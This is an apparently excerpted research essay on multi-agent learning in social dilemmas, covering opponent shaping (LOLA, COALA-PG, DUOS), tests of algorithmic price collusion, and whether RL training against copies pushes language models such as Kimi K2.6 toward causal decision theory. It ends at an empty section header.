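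This count treats lose-shift as cooperative. When the prediction was tested on moves instead of strategies, it scored about 0.95 for whether the learners would both defect in at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether they would both cooperate that often. Near and beyond the boundary, only one learner cooperated in a fair share of rounds. The formula is therefore better at predicting when learners stop mostly defecting than when they fully cooperate.

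The main tests left out learners with step sizes below 0.1 and learners that took their lower-valued action in fewer than 5% of rounds. With such slow learning and so little exploration, runs from different starting points often still gave different results after 200 million rounds. Real training runs are usually far shorter, so whether two copies end up cooperating may depend mostly on where they started.

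## Learners that anticipate the copy's learning

Policy-gradient learners that start out unresponsive drift into mutual defection even in a repeated game. But if a learner starts returning cooperation, its copy's next update will make the copy more cooperative. An ordinary policy gradient leaves out this effect because it holds the copy's policy fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that includes it. Later researchers call the general approach *opponent shaping*.

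### Differentiating through the next update

Let θ₁ be your parameters and θ₂ your copy's. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise u₁(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff against the copy's present policy. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to raise

u₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)), where Δθ₂ = η ∂u₂/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the update the copy would make if it were an ordinary learner with step size η, called the *look-ahead rate*. It depends on θ₁ because the copy's payoff depends on what you do. For small updates, the direction in which LOLA moves θ₁ is

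∂u₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂u₁/∂θ₂)(∂²u₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the own-action gradient. The second term, which is new, multiplies how much you gain when the copy's parameters change by how much your parameters affect the direction of that change. The joint gradient instead counts a change in the copy's current policy that happens along with yours.

In the one-shot points game, LOLA's extra term is zero. Your copy's payoff is 2p − q, so its gradient with respect to its own action is −1 whatever p is. You can't affect its next update, so LOLA learns to defect, just as an ordinary gradient learner does. In some other one-shot games, LOLA pushes you harder towards defection than the ordinary gradient does. For example, if a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 2, the copy's gradient becomes −1 − 2p. Cooperating more then increases the copy's gain from defecting, so the extra term also pushes you towards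 defecting.

This changes once policies can respond to earlier moves. Suppose you and your copy play the points game repeatedly, and each of you responds only to the other's last move. You cooperate with probability a after your copy cooperated and b after it defected. If both of you start with a = b = 0.5, the gradients of your average payoff are:

| | Ordinary learner | LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
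| Cooperating after cooperation (a) | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2η |
| Cooperating after defection (b) | −0.5 | −0.5 − 2η |

An ordinary learner lowers both probabilities equally and remains unresponsive, while a LOLA learner opens a gap between them, which is the start of tit-for-tat. Once the gap exceeds 1/2, the copy's gradient points towards cooperation. But if η is below 0.25, a LOLA learner at this starting point still lowers a, though more slowly than b, so two such learners may end up defecting before the gap exceeds 1/2.

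### What two LOLA learners do

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each payoff was 2 points lower than in the points game. Each learner had its own parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The scores given here have the 2 points added back. When the learners used exact gradients, pairs of LOLA learners averaged 0.94 points a round over 50 training runs, and pairs of ordinary learners averaged 0.02. The LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat. When they estimated the gradients from samples of play, they averaged 0.83.

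In a separate test, two ordinary learners scored 0.01 each, and two LOLA learners scored 0.96 each. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner scored 0.72 and the ordinary learner scored 0.46. Either player therefore gains by switching to LOLA, whichever method the other uses.

A LOLA learner needs the other player's parameters and payoffs to calculate the extra term. This is easy for copies that share parameters, but separate learners would have to estimate each other's policies from their moves. In the game Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA learners picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored colour.

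LOLA can also keep cooperation from decaying. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) started pairs of learners near a cooperative strategy in a prisoner's dilemma where each could see the other's policy. Ordinary learners began to lose cooperation after a few hundred updates, because their gradients pointed towards cooperating unconditionally. LOLA learners also became more forgiving, but they were still cooperating after 1,000 updates.

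### Learning to shape without second derivatives

LOLA's extra term contains a second derivative that is hard to estimate from play, and it accounts for only the other player's next update. COALA-PG, introduced in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), avoids both problems by treating the other player's learning as part of a longer game. A learning-aware agent plays many episodes in a row against an ordinary learner that updates after each one. The agent remembers all the episodes and updates only at the end, using its total reward. Ordinary policy-gradient training can then identify the moves that lead the other player to learn something useful to the agent.

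This is difficult because ordinary learners usually average over a batch of games before updating. Suppose the batch is 16 parallel games. Cooperating once loses the agent 1 point in one game, but it also slightly changes the other player's update, which affects all 16 games afterwards. If that change gives the agent 0.1 points in each later game, it gains 1.6 points for the 1 it lost. An earlier method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), counts the immediate loss in full but averages the later gains, so it scores the move at −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. COALA-PG also divides the immediate loss by 16, so its score is about +0.04. This correction matters more with larger batches.

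Meulemans and colleagues used the same payoffs as the points game. Their agents learned *extortion* when trained against ordinary learners. William Press and Freeman Dyson described this kind of strategy in 2012. For example, an extortioner might cooperate 60% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after it defects. The other player then does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.2 points a round instead of 0, while the extortioner gets 1.4.

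When two extortioners meet, each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so both learn to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues found that this led to full cooperation in mixed groups, where learning-aware agents trained against both ordinary learners and one another. In the neural network version, three quarters of opponents were ordinary learners, and the agents were not told which kind they faced. M-FOS agents ended up defecting in the same test.

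Learning-aware agents that trained only against one another also defected. These agents update only after the whole series of episodes ends, so they never observe one another learning, and the training signal contains no information about how defection changes a partner's later policy. Making copies learning-aware may therefore not be enough to prevent defection if they train only among themselves.

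The mixed-group result needs independent confirmation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because no code was available. Their version learned to exploit ordinary learners, but they could not reproduce the mixed-group training. The fault may lie in their reconstruction, though they did reproduce LOLA's original scores almost exactly.

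### Adapting within a single game

Mixed groups may not need explicit ordinary learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, which shares several authors with the COALA-PG work, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose networks read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. It had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent it was facing. Two different training methods led to cooperation between the learning agents.

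Weis and colleagues trace this to three steps, which they tested separately:

1. Agents trained against random fixed strategies learn to identify an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within one game, without changing their parameters. This is *in-context learning*.
2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learns to extort it, because the frozen agent's adaptation within the game can be steered.
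3. Two agents that start from these extortion policies and train against each other learn to cooperate.

Each agent is therefore an ordinary learner within a game and a shaper across games, so the population does not need fixed groups of learners and shapers.

Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game either that they faced another learner or which fixed strategy they faced. The agents then had no need to adapt during the game, so a partner had no adaptation to shape. Telling copies what they face can therefore prevent this kind of cooperation. Agents that trained only against another learner also defected, but they had skipped the initial training on games between fixed strategies too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied opponents.

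### Shaping in language models

Language models already adapt in context, but most of the evidence about them comes from shapers playing ordinary learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to shape another instance that was an ordinary learner. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each earned 1 point a round, while a shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. Starting from the same pretrained model as the shaper didn't protect the opponent. The experiments didn't test two shapers playing each other.

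*Advantage Alignment*, a successor to LOLA, trains reciprocity more directly. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the policy's average. In the formula given by *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a learner replaces its own advantage A₁ at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of its past A₁] × A₂(t),

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, γ the discount factor and β the weight on shaping. If the game has gone well for the learner so far, the extra term rewards actions that help the other player. If it has gone badly, the term rewards actions that hurt them.

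Piche and colleagues adapted this method to language models after finding that ordinary training made the models greedy. The resulting models cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors and resisted agents trained to exploit them. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the method's earlier result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but had to rebuild the experiment because the released code was for other environments. They did not get the original result in any of six runs.

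### The consistency problem

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA learners play each other, both assumptions are wrong. In the table of gradients above, with η = 0.5, you would predict that your copy is about to become less likely to return your cooperation. It actually becomes more likely to, because it is making the same calculation.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) examines higher-order LOLA as a fix. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other player uses LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes that the other player uses second-order LOLA, and so on. If the updates converge as the order increases, the limit is consistent, because each learner correctly predicts the other's update.

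Updates don't always settle as learners anticipate more levels of each other's learning. In one simple game, one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and each tries to minimise (x + y)² minus twice their own number. Starting from zero with a look-ahead rate of 1, an ordinary learner moves by 2, a LOLA learner by 6, and the next two orders by 14 and 30. A higher order may not help in practice either. When Foerster and colleagues matched a second-order learner with a LOLA learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both scored less than two LOLA learners do against each other.

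Willi and colleagues' own method, COLA, looks for consistent updates directly. If f₁ and f₂ are the two players' updates, consistency requires

f₁ = α ∂/∂θ₁ u₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α ∂/∂θ₂ u₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂),

where α is both the step size and the look-ahead rate. COLA trains neural networks to satisfy both equations as nearly as possible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high look-ahead rate, it found a noisy version of tit-for-tat with nearly the best total payoff, while higher-order LOLA diverged. At a low rate, every method they tried learned to defect. COLA's updates were also much less consistent in this game than in the others, though still far more so than those of higher-order LOLA at the high rate.

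Consistency doesn't settle what the learners should do, since the equations can have several solutions. Willi and colleagues prove this for the number-picking game, and it is also true of the one-shot points game, where the first equation becomes

f₁ = α (2 ∂f₂/∂p − 1).

One solution is for both players to lower their probability of cooperating by α every time. This is what LOLA of any order does. But the following updates are consistent too, with s = (p − q)/(2α):

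f₁ = −α + 2α (cos s − sin s)

f₂ = −α + 2α (cos s + sin s).

When p and q are equal, both updates are +α, so both players become more cooperative. Each player's update depends on the other's current policy, so if you raised p slightly, your copy's update would rise by the same amount. This makes raising p worthwhile, as it is under the joint gradient. Two copies could therefore predict each other perfectly and still learn either to cooperate or to defect.

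Consistency also doesn't fix what Willi and colleagues call LOLA's arrogance. A LOLA learner tries to steer the other player without adapting to the other player's steering. In the number-picking game, ordinary learners can settle wherever x + y = 1, but LOLA learners push past these points to outcomes that are worse for both. COLA's consistent learners didn't settle at those points either, although researchers had blamed the problem on LOLA's false assumption.

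### Why a false assumption can work

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that LOLA succeeds in self-play, despite modeling its copy as an ordinary learner, because it looks only a short way ahead, which keeps the error small. The simulated learner starts from the copy's actual parameters. After one or two simulated updates it still behaves much like the copy, so LOLA is in effect training against another shaper. After 20 updates the simulated learner is easy to exploit, and LOLA learns to extort it.

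Their experiments support this explanation. Pairs of LOLA learners cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but scored poorly when they looked 20 ahead, because each was trying to extort a copy that would not give in. They had not learned to defect unconditionally, since a policy trained with 20 updates of look-ahead extorted a new ordinary learner. Adding an ordinary gradient against the copy's actual policy improved their scores. The results were similar whether the two learners had separate parameters or one learner played itself.

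Another way to avoid the problem is to train against copies without assuming how they learn. Lee and colleagues trained a network, DUOS, to serve as the agent's learning rule. After each match, DUOS uses the agent's own experience to update the agent's policy. In its initial training, the opponents were copies of itself in 40% of cases, ordinary learners in another 40%, and agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected in the remaining 20%.

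In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using the DUOS rule started from random policies and cooperated with their copies in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. They did about as well with agents whose rule came from a separate training run. Against an ordinary learner, the DUOS agent was cooperating in only 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9%.

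Training against copies seems to be essential. M-FOS agents trained only to exploit ordinary learners scored slightly less with their own copies than two ordinary learners did with each other, while M-FOS agents that had also trained against each other scored slightly more than DUOS. But DUOS's cooperation with copies is weak evidence about selfish shapers, because when Lee and colleagues trained it against itself, they gave each copy the average of the two payoffs. This team reward favours cooperation even without shaping.

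Other proposals change what the learner predicts. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) differentiates through the other player's beliefs instead of its parameters, but its results are less reliable in more complex games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, and proves that these agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

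## Telling reciprocity from correlation

Two copies that cooperate in every round leave the same record whether they are reciprocating or their choices are merely correlated. If one copy defected alone, the other would treat it worse in later rounds if they were reciprocating, but not if their choices were merely correlated. Lone defections are rare in the correlated case, because whatever makes one copy defect usually makes the other defect too.

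In the points game, defecting alone gains you 1 point immediately. Let L be the discounted points you then lose because of your copy's response, if its policy stays the same and you return to your usual strategy. L is γ/(1 − γ) when you both play grim trigger, γ when you both play Pavlov, and 0 when you both always cooperate. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if L is at least 1.

The correlation r can't replace L, because reciprocity also produces correlation. For example, if two Pavlov players each slip independently in 5% of rounds, they both defect once after a slip. Their defections therefore tend to coincide, and over many rounds r is about 0.59. An observer who saw only the overall frequencies of their moves might conclude that they share a random draw.

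To measure L, an experimenter has to force a defection. This is the kind of intervention that causal decision theory (CDT) imagines.

### What each source predicts

| Change | If reciprocity sustains cooperation | If correlation sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the copies without memory | They defect | They can still cooperate |
| Play one round, or announce the last one | They learn to defect in that round | They can still cooperate in it |
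| Force one defection | The copy cooperates less in later rounds | The copy carries on as before |
| Replace the copy with a fixed defector | The agent cooperates less | The agent keeps cooperating at a loss |
| Replace the copy with a separately trained agent | Cooperation lasts if their responses fit together | Cooperation lasts if the other agent happens to cooperate |
| Give the copies separate random draws | Little changes | Cooperation may end if the shared draw was the link |
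| Freeze one copy and retrain the other | The retrained copy keeps cooperating | The retrained copy learns to defect |

Deleting a trained network's memory to test for reciprocity gives it an input it has never seen, so it is better to train new agents without memory. *Learned Collusion* (2023) points out that memoryless Q-values can't support collusion once exploration dies out, whereas coupled learners cooperate because they keep exploring. If the agents still cooperate without memory, their policies can't be retaliating, but if cooperation disappears, fading exploration may be the reason.

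The experimenter should also switch learning off when forcing the defection. In the earlier example of coupled learners, one experimental defection led to a round of mutual defection and then to renewed cooperation. Neither learner had any memory, yet the sequence looked just like punishment and forgiveness. If both Q-tables had been frozen, the defector's copy would have kept cooperating.

Separating the random draws matters most during training, when copies that share a draw can learn to cooperate even if they pool their rewards. Once they always cooperate, their actions no longer depend on the draws, so separating the draws has no effect.

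### Forcing a price cut

Economists have used the forced-deviation test on pricing algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that each choose among 15 prices. Each firm has its own Q-table, sees both prices from the previous period, and explores less as it learns. In the paper's main setting, the firms' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

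After the strategies had settled, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other firm followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first firm returned to its own in the next period. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 pairs.

The other firm cut its price in response, and in most cases both firms returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other firm cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first firm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

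Two controls also suggest reciprocity. Firms without memory ended up close to competitive prices. When firms with memory had a discount factor of only 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could have come from rounding to the available prices.

Calvano and colleagues add that after a small forced price cut, both firms cut their prices further before raising them again. They argue that a system returning to its resting point would not do this. That argument is more convincing for smooth systems than for Q-tables, where neighbouring prices can have quite different entries.

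### Genuine or spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call high prices *genuine* collusion if the threat of punishment sustains them, and *spurious* if the algorithms are just missing a chance to earn more. They simulated firms selling identical goods that cost 1 to make and customers will buy for up to 2.

Without memory, firms that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Firms that started with very optimistic Q-values and did no random exploration settled at much higher prices. Optimistic firms also charged high prices when they had memory but hardly valued the future, so fear of punishment can't explain those prices. Randomly exploring firms charged high prices only when they were patient, and then earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. Forced price cuts led to punishment among these patient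 firms but not among the optimistic firms that lacked memory or patience.

Genuine collusion depends on reciprocity, while spurious collusion can come from correlation or ignorance. Two copies that never try defecting may cooperate forever without punishment or any link between them, so evidence against reciprocity doesn't establish correlation. Abada and Lambin (2020) argued from simulations of battery operators that imperfect exploration could explain seeming collusion. But Meylahn and Schäfer's learners never stopped exploring, and the Pavlov strategy still dominated in some games, so fading exploration can't fully explain seeming collusion.

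The most thorough challenge to the 2020 result is recent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the original market, trained 1,024 pairs and froze their strategies. They confirmed the basic result, as the forced one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then ran further tests:

- **Forced price rise.** In 960 pairs the other firm cut its price in response, much as it did after a price cut.
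- **Starting from every possible pair of prices.** In 914 pairs, all 225 starting points led back to the same long-run prices or cycle of prices, so the pair would have returned after any disturbance.
- **A partner that really punishes.** When the partner cooperated until the first undercut and then priced competitively forever, 77% of the trained firms undercut it within four periods.
- **The best possible deviation.** A firm that knew its partner's frozen strategy and planned the best response to it could raise its discounted profits by 17.5% on average.

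The tests that raise a price and the tests that try every starting point are weak evidence against punishment. Grim trigger also punishes price rises, as Calvano and colleagues note in their 2023 paper. Pavlov returns to mutual cooperation from all four outcomes of the previous round, but it does punish defection, and the punishment can be enough to deter it.

The best-response test is much stronger, because it measures how much one firm could gain if a developer retrained it perfectly while the other firm's strategy stayed fixed. If punishment fully deterred deviation, the gain would be zero. Both firms were playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had found that both firms did so in about half of their pairs, counting only the situations the firms reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered single price changes and missed longer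 plans. Training length explains part of the gap, since the average gain was 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until the strategies were stable. The learned responses therefore seem to deter a brief price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts.

Other work from 2026 still treats the learned strategies as retaliation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* models them as a set of punishments, one for each player who might deviate, and cites the 2020 experiment as evidence. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* looks for punishment in a map of which prices lead to which. In collusive pairs, most routes back to the long-run prices pass through a few states, and fewer states lead there directly. Pavlov produces this pattern too, because after one player defects alone, both must defect before they can cooperate again.

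Even the one-period result may depend on the learning algorithm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested learners that store and reuse past experiences. At different points in training, only about 29% to 41% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable, although the profitable ones gained at most 1%.

### When correlation finds what reciprocity maintains

Bertrand and colleagues' learner, whose two copies share one Q-table, is a harder case because the answer changes during training. In the earlier example without exploration, the copies defected for 17 rounds, played lose-shift for four and then settled on Pavlov. Suppose you freeze the table, wait for a round in which both copies are about to cooperate, and force one of them to defect. Its payoffs are:

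| Round | Lose-shift, undisturbed | Lose-shift, forced defection | Pavlov, undisturbed | Pavlov, forced defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

Under lose-shift, the defector gains 0.20 and loses nothing later, because both copies were going to defect in round 2 anyway. Cooperation at this stage therefore depends entirely on correlation. Under Pavlov, the defector gains 0.20 but loses 1.60 in the next round, which is worth 0.96 at a discount factor of 0.6. It ends up 0.76 worse off, so reciprocity sustains cooperation.

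Retraining one copy against a frozen version of the other gives the same result. The best response to a frozen lose-shift player is to always defect, which earns 3.80 and 2 in alternate rounds instead of the 3.60 and 2 from playing lose-shift, while the best response to a frozen Pavlov player is Pavlov.

Correlation also led the copies to Pavlov. They began cooperating in the same round. They stopped defecting after mutual cooperation because whenever one did, the other did too, and defecting earned only 2. If the other copy had cooperated, defecting would have earned 3.80 and might have remained the preferred move.

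The punishments came from the original policy. Without exploration, the copies always make the same move as each other, so the table keeps its starting preference for defecting after mismatched rounds. This preference works as a deterrent, although the copies did not learn it from experience. With a little exploration, mismatched rounds occur, and the copies can learn that defecting is the better response to them as long as both play Pavlov.

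### Strangers and modified copies

Whether an agent can cooperate with a stranger depends on whether their strategies are compatible. Two Pavlov players from separate training runs will cooperate within two rounds, whatever happened before they met. But Pavlov may never settle into cooperation with tit-for-tat, even though both reciprocate. If they start after mutual defection, Pavlov cooperates alone, then tit-for-tat cooperates alone, then both defect, and the cycle repeats. In the points game, each averages 1/3 of a point per round.

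Pricing algorithms have many more ways to miscoordinate. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained firm with one it had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The firms kept learning, without random exploration, and recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired firms that had not trained together, but with learning switched off. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

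That collapse is compatible with reciprocity, since each pair may have learned its own way of punishing and forgiving. Agents can also cooperate with strangers without reciprocity. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and co-workers in which collusion carried over to new partners when each firm could see only its own last price. Such a firm can't respond to its partner once it stops learning.

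Suppose a developer modifies one of two cooperating copies. If joint credit taught both to always cooperate, the modified copy will learn to defect when trained further on its own reward. It will then earn 2 points a round, while the unmodified copy keeps cooperating and loses 1. Grim trigger would deter a patient copy from defecting. Pavlov protects the unmodified copy less well, because against a constant defector in the points game it cooperates every other round and averages −0.5.

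If the modification only causes an occasional mistake, copies that always cooperate do better than copies that punish. The unmodified copy loses 2 points when the other accidentally defects, and both cooperate again in the next round.

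## Whether training against copies teaches causal decision theory

Most of the learners discussed so far, such as Q-learners that store a few numbers, cannot say whether defecting against a copy is rational. A language model can answer that question and give its view of Newcomb's problem, so training it to defect against its copies might also lead it to favour causal decision theory (CDT) in conversations and decisions unrelated to the training games.

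The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Standard training methods give an agent credit only for its own action.
2. They therefore reinforce defection when the agent plays a copy.
3. When a language model defects against a copy, it usually gets there by causal reasoning.
4. Reinforcing that reasoning in games also changes what the model endorses elsewhere.

The claims about training rest mainly on the own-action gradient and on the proof by Bell and colleagues that value learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. The claims about language models are newer. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked in 2024 whether training against copies would make a model favour CDT in general, and *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an initial experiment from August 2026.

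### What the training gives credit for

Ordinary training can still teach copies to cooperate if they share a random draw. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this exception but concedes that developers don't normally train models that way.

The same commenter suggests that the environment itself could be correlated with the policy. Suppose an agent plays many versions of the points game, and each prompt states how closely the other player mimics the agent's policy. The agent always cooperates with a player that follows its policy 90% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, and it averages 0.9 points. It always defects against one that follows its policy half the time, and it averages 0.5. Even without a baseline, policy-gradient training doesn't reinforce cooperation on average, although the higher rewards come with cooperating. Within each version,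 defecting still earns 1 point more than cooperating under any fixed policy, and a baseline only reduces the noise in the updates. A value learner that couldn't tell the versions apart might be misled, much as the coupled Q-learners were.

A more serious objection is that developers decide who gets which reward. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* argues that standard reinforcement learning favours CDT because it varies an agent's action while the policy, and so the copy's behaviour, stays fixed. A reader replied that an instance will learn to cooperate if it earns reward when its copies do well. Mallen answered that pooling rewards changes the game, not the agent's decision theory, because an agent that follows CDT also cooperates if it receives its copy's points. That is right about pooled rewards, but it doesn't cover joint credit, where each copy keeps its own reward and both copies' actions are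 credited for it. The premise about credit therefore holds for common methods, but a developer could choose a method that makes it false.

The reward may also come from a judge instead of the game. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked how an agent's decision theory depends on whoever gives its reward. A judge who sees only that you cooperated, and rates you by your expected payoff, may infer that your copy probably cooperated too. Training on such ratings favours cooperation if the judge thinks the correlation r is above 1/2. A later comment on *Language models can be utility-maximising agents* describes the general case, in which a model learns to predict utility from observed actions. An agent that then picks the action with the highest predicted utility follows evidential decision theory (EDT). But a judge who had measured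 the policy's cooperation rate would learn nothing about the copy from one action, and would rate defectors higher.

Even when training credits only an agent's own action, it can't reinforce defection in a model that cooperates in every sample. Selection between models could also favor cooperation. One reader of the Kimi post compares models to separate populations, where defectors spread within each population but populations of cooperators earn more and might replace the others. Developers do choose between models, but these choices are far less frequent than gradient updates, so the pressure within each training run is probably stronger.

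### How untrained models treat copies

If defecting goes with causal reasoning, models that defect against copies should give different reasons from models that cooperate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and took ten samples at each level.

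When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout.

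The percentages are ambiguous. If a model takes 70% similarity to mean that its copy will make the same choice 70% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, it should defect in the points game, because by Lewis's argument cooperating is better only above 75%. If it instead assumes that the copy will defect whenever it doesn't follow the model's choice, cooperating at 70% is worth 0.4 and defecting is worth 0, and the threshold falls to 50%. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the second assumption. They built an equilibrium concept on the same idea, in which each player expects the other to join any change of strategy with probability b. In their prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2.

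The models' written reasoning mostly fits the premise. Kundu and colleagues had another language model label the reasons in each answer. Appeals to superrationality became more common as similarity rose, reaching 96% in some conditions, while appeals to the total welfare of both players were rare. The models seem to have cooperated because they expected to earn more, not out of kindness. The researchers also read answers themselves and found that models such as GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker they couldn't influence, and so defected even at 100% similarity.

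But the models don't always base their cooperation on a sound estimate of r. Three models cooperated in some samples when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored these scores, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of samples, respectively, when the score was 100%. A model that cooperates because coin tosses matched either isn't following EDT or is following it badly.

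*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* used a plainer prompt, telling thirteen models that the other player ran the same model and asking them to maximise their own reward. Its scores run from 0 for the Nash equilibrium to 1 for the best joint outcome, so in the points game a score would equal the cooperation rate. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. Untrained models therefore seem to fall between the two theories, with large differences between models and between prompts.

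Their answers about Newcomb's problem are more uniform. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in 2025 that every model tested chose one box, and warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. An informal follow-up in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, got the same result from seven newer models. (The title also refers to their answers to the smoking lesion problem and a probability puzzle.) When the author replaced the million dollars with $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. The post takes this as a sign that they weren't reasoning from principle. But with those amounts, EDT recommends both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, so the models that switched may have been the ones following EDT.

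### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

The August 2026 experiment used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each post a card that says HOLD to keep the standard price or SLASH to cut it. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. The researchers chose prompts on which Kimi's cooperation rate varied before training.

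At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's mean. They trained a small set of added weights for 70 steps, until the behaviour converged, using 35,840 answers in all.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 − 8)/15 = −1/15. Each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and scores 16/15. The mean is 1/2, so training makes the defecting answers more likely and the cooperating answers less likely, by equal amounts. Other splits give the same gap:

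| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13/15 | 2 | 15/16 |
| 8 | −1/15 | 16/15 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2/15 | 1/16 |

A defector always scores 17/15 more than a cooperator. The gap would be exactly 1 if answers also faced themselves. Because they don't, a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its opponents than a defector has, which lowers its score by another 2/15. The group's mean score equals the share of cooperators, so it falls as training proceeds, just as the payoff u(p,p) = p falls in self-play. If all 16 answers agree, every score equals the mean and nothing changes.

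The researchers compared each answer with all the others instead of pairing the answers off, which removed the noise that comes from chance pairings. In small groups, this noise would sometimes reinforce the wrong choice. For example, if a group of four happened to pair its two cooperators together and its two defectors together, the cooperators would score higher.

Each update changes the probability of an answer's whole text, including the reasoning before the choice, so training on a game could strengthen a way of thinking. In the sample answers to the stallholder prompt from steps 1 and 35, the model considered the argument from dominance, rejected it because an identical instance would choose the same card, and chose HOLD. In the sample from step 70, the model also noted that the other vendor was identical, but it argued that holding would make sense only if its choice could influence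 the other vendor, and that simultaneous moves made this impossible. It chose SLASH.

Half of the prompts pay a lone defector 10 points instead of 2, so they are not the points game. If copies with separate draws all cooperate with probability p on those prompts, each expects 9p − 8p² points. The best shared policy cooperates only 56% of the time and earns about 2.5 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. For an agent that thinks it is as likely to cooperate as to defect, EDT recommends cooperating only if r is above 5/6, up from 1/2. A model could therefore defect fairly often on these prompts without favoring CDT. These prompts also have more influence on training, because with 8 cooperators, defectors earn 5.4 points more than cooperators.

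Four prompts state that the model's choice has no direct effect on its copy's choice and that the copy may choose differently. Both statements are true, but they encourage the model to reason causally.

### How Kimi's answers changed

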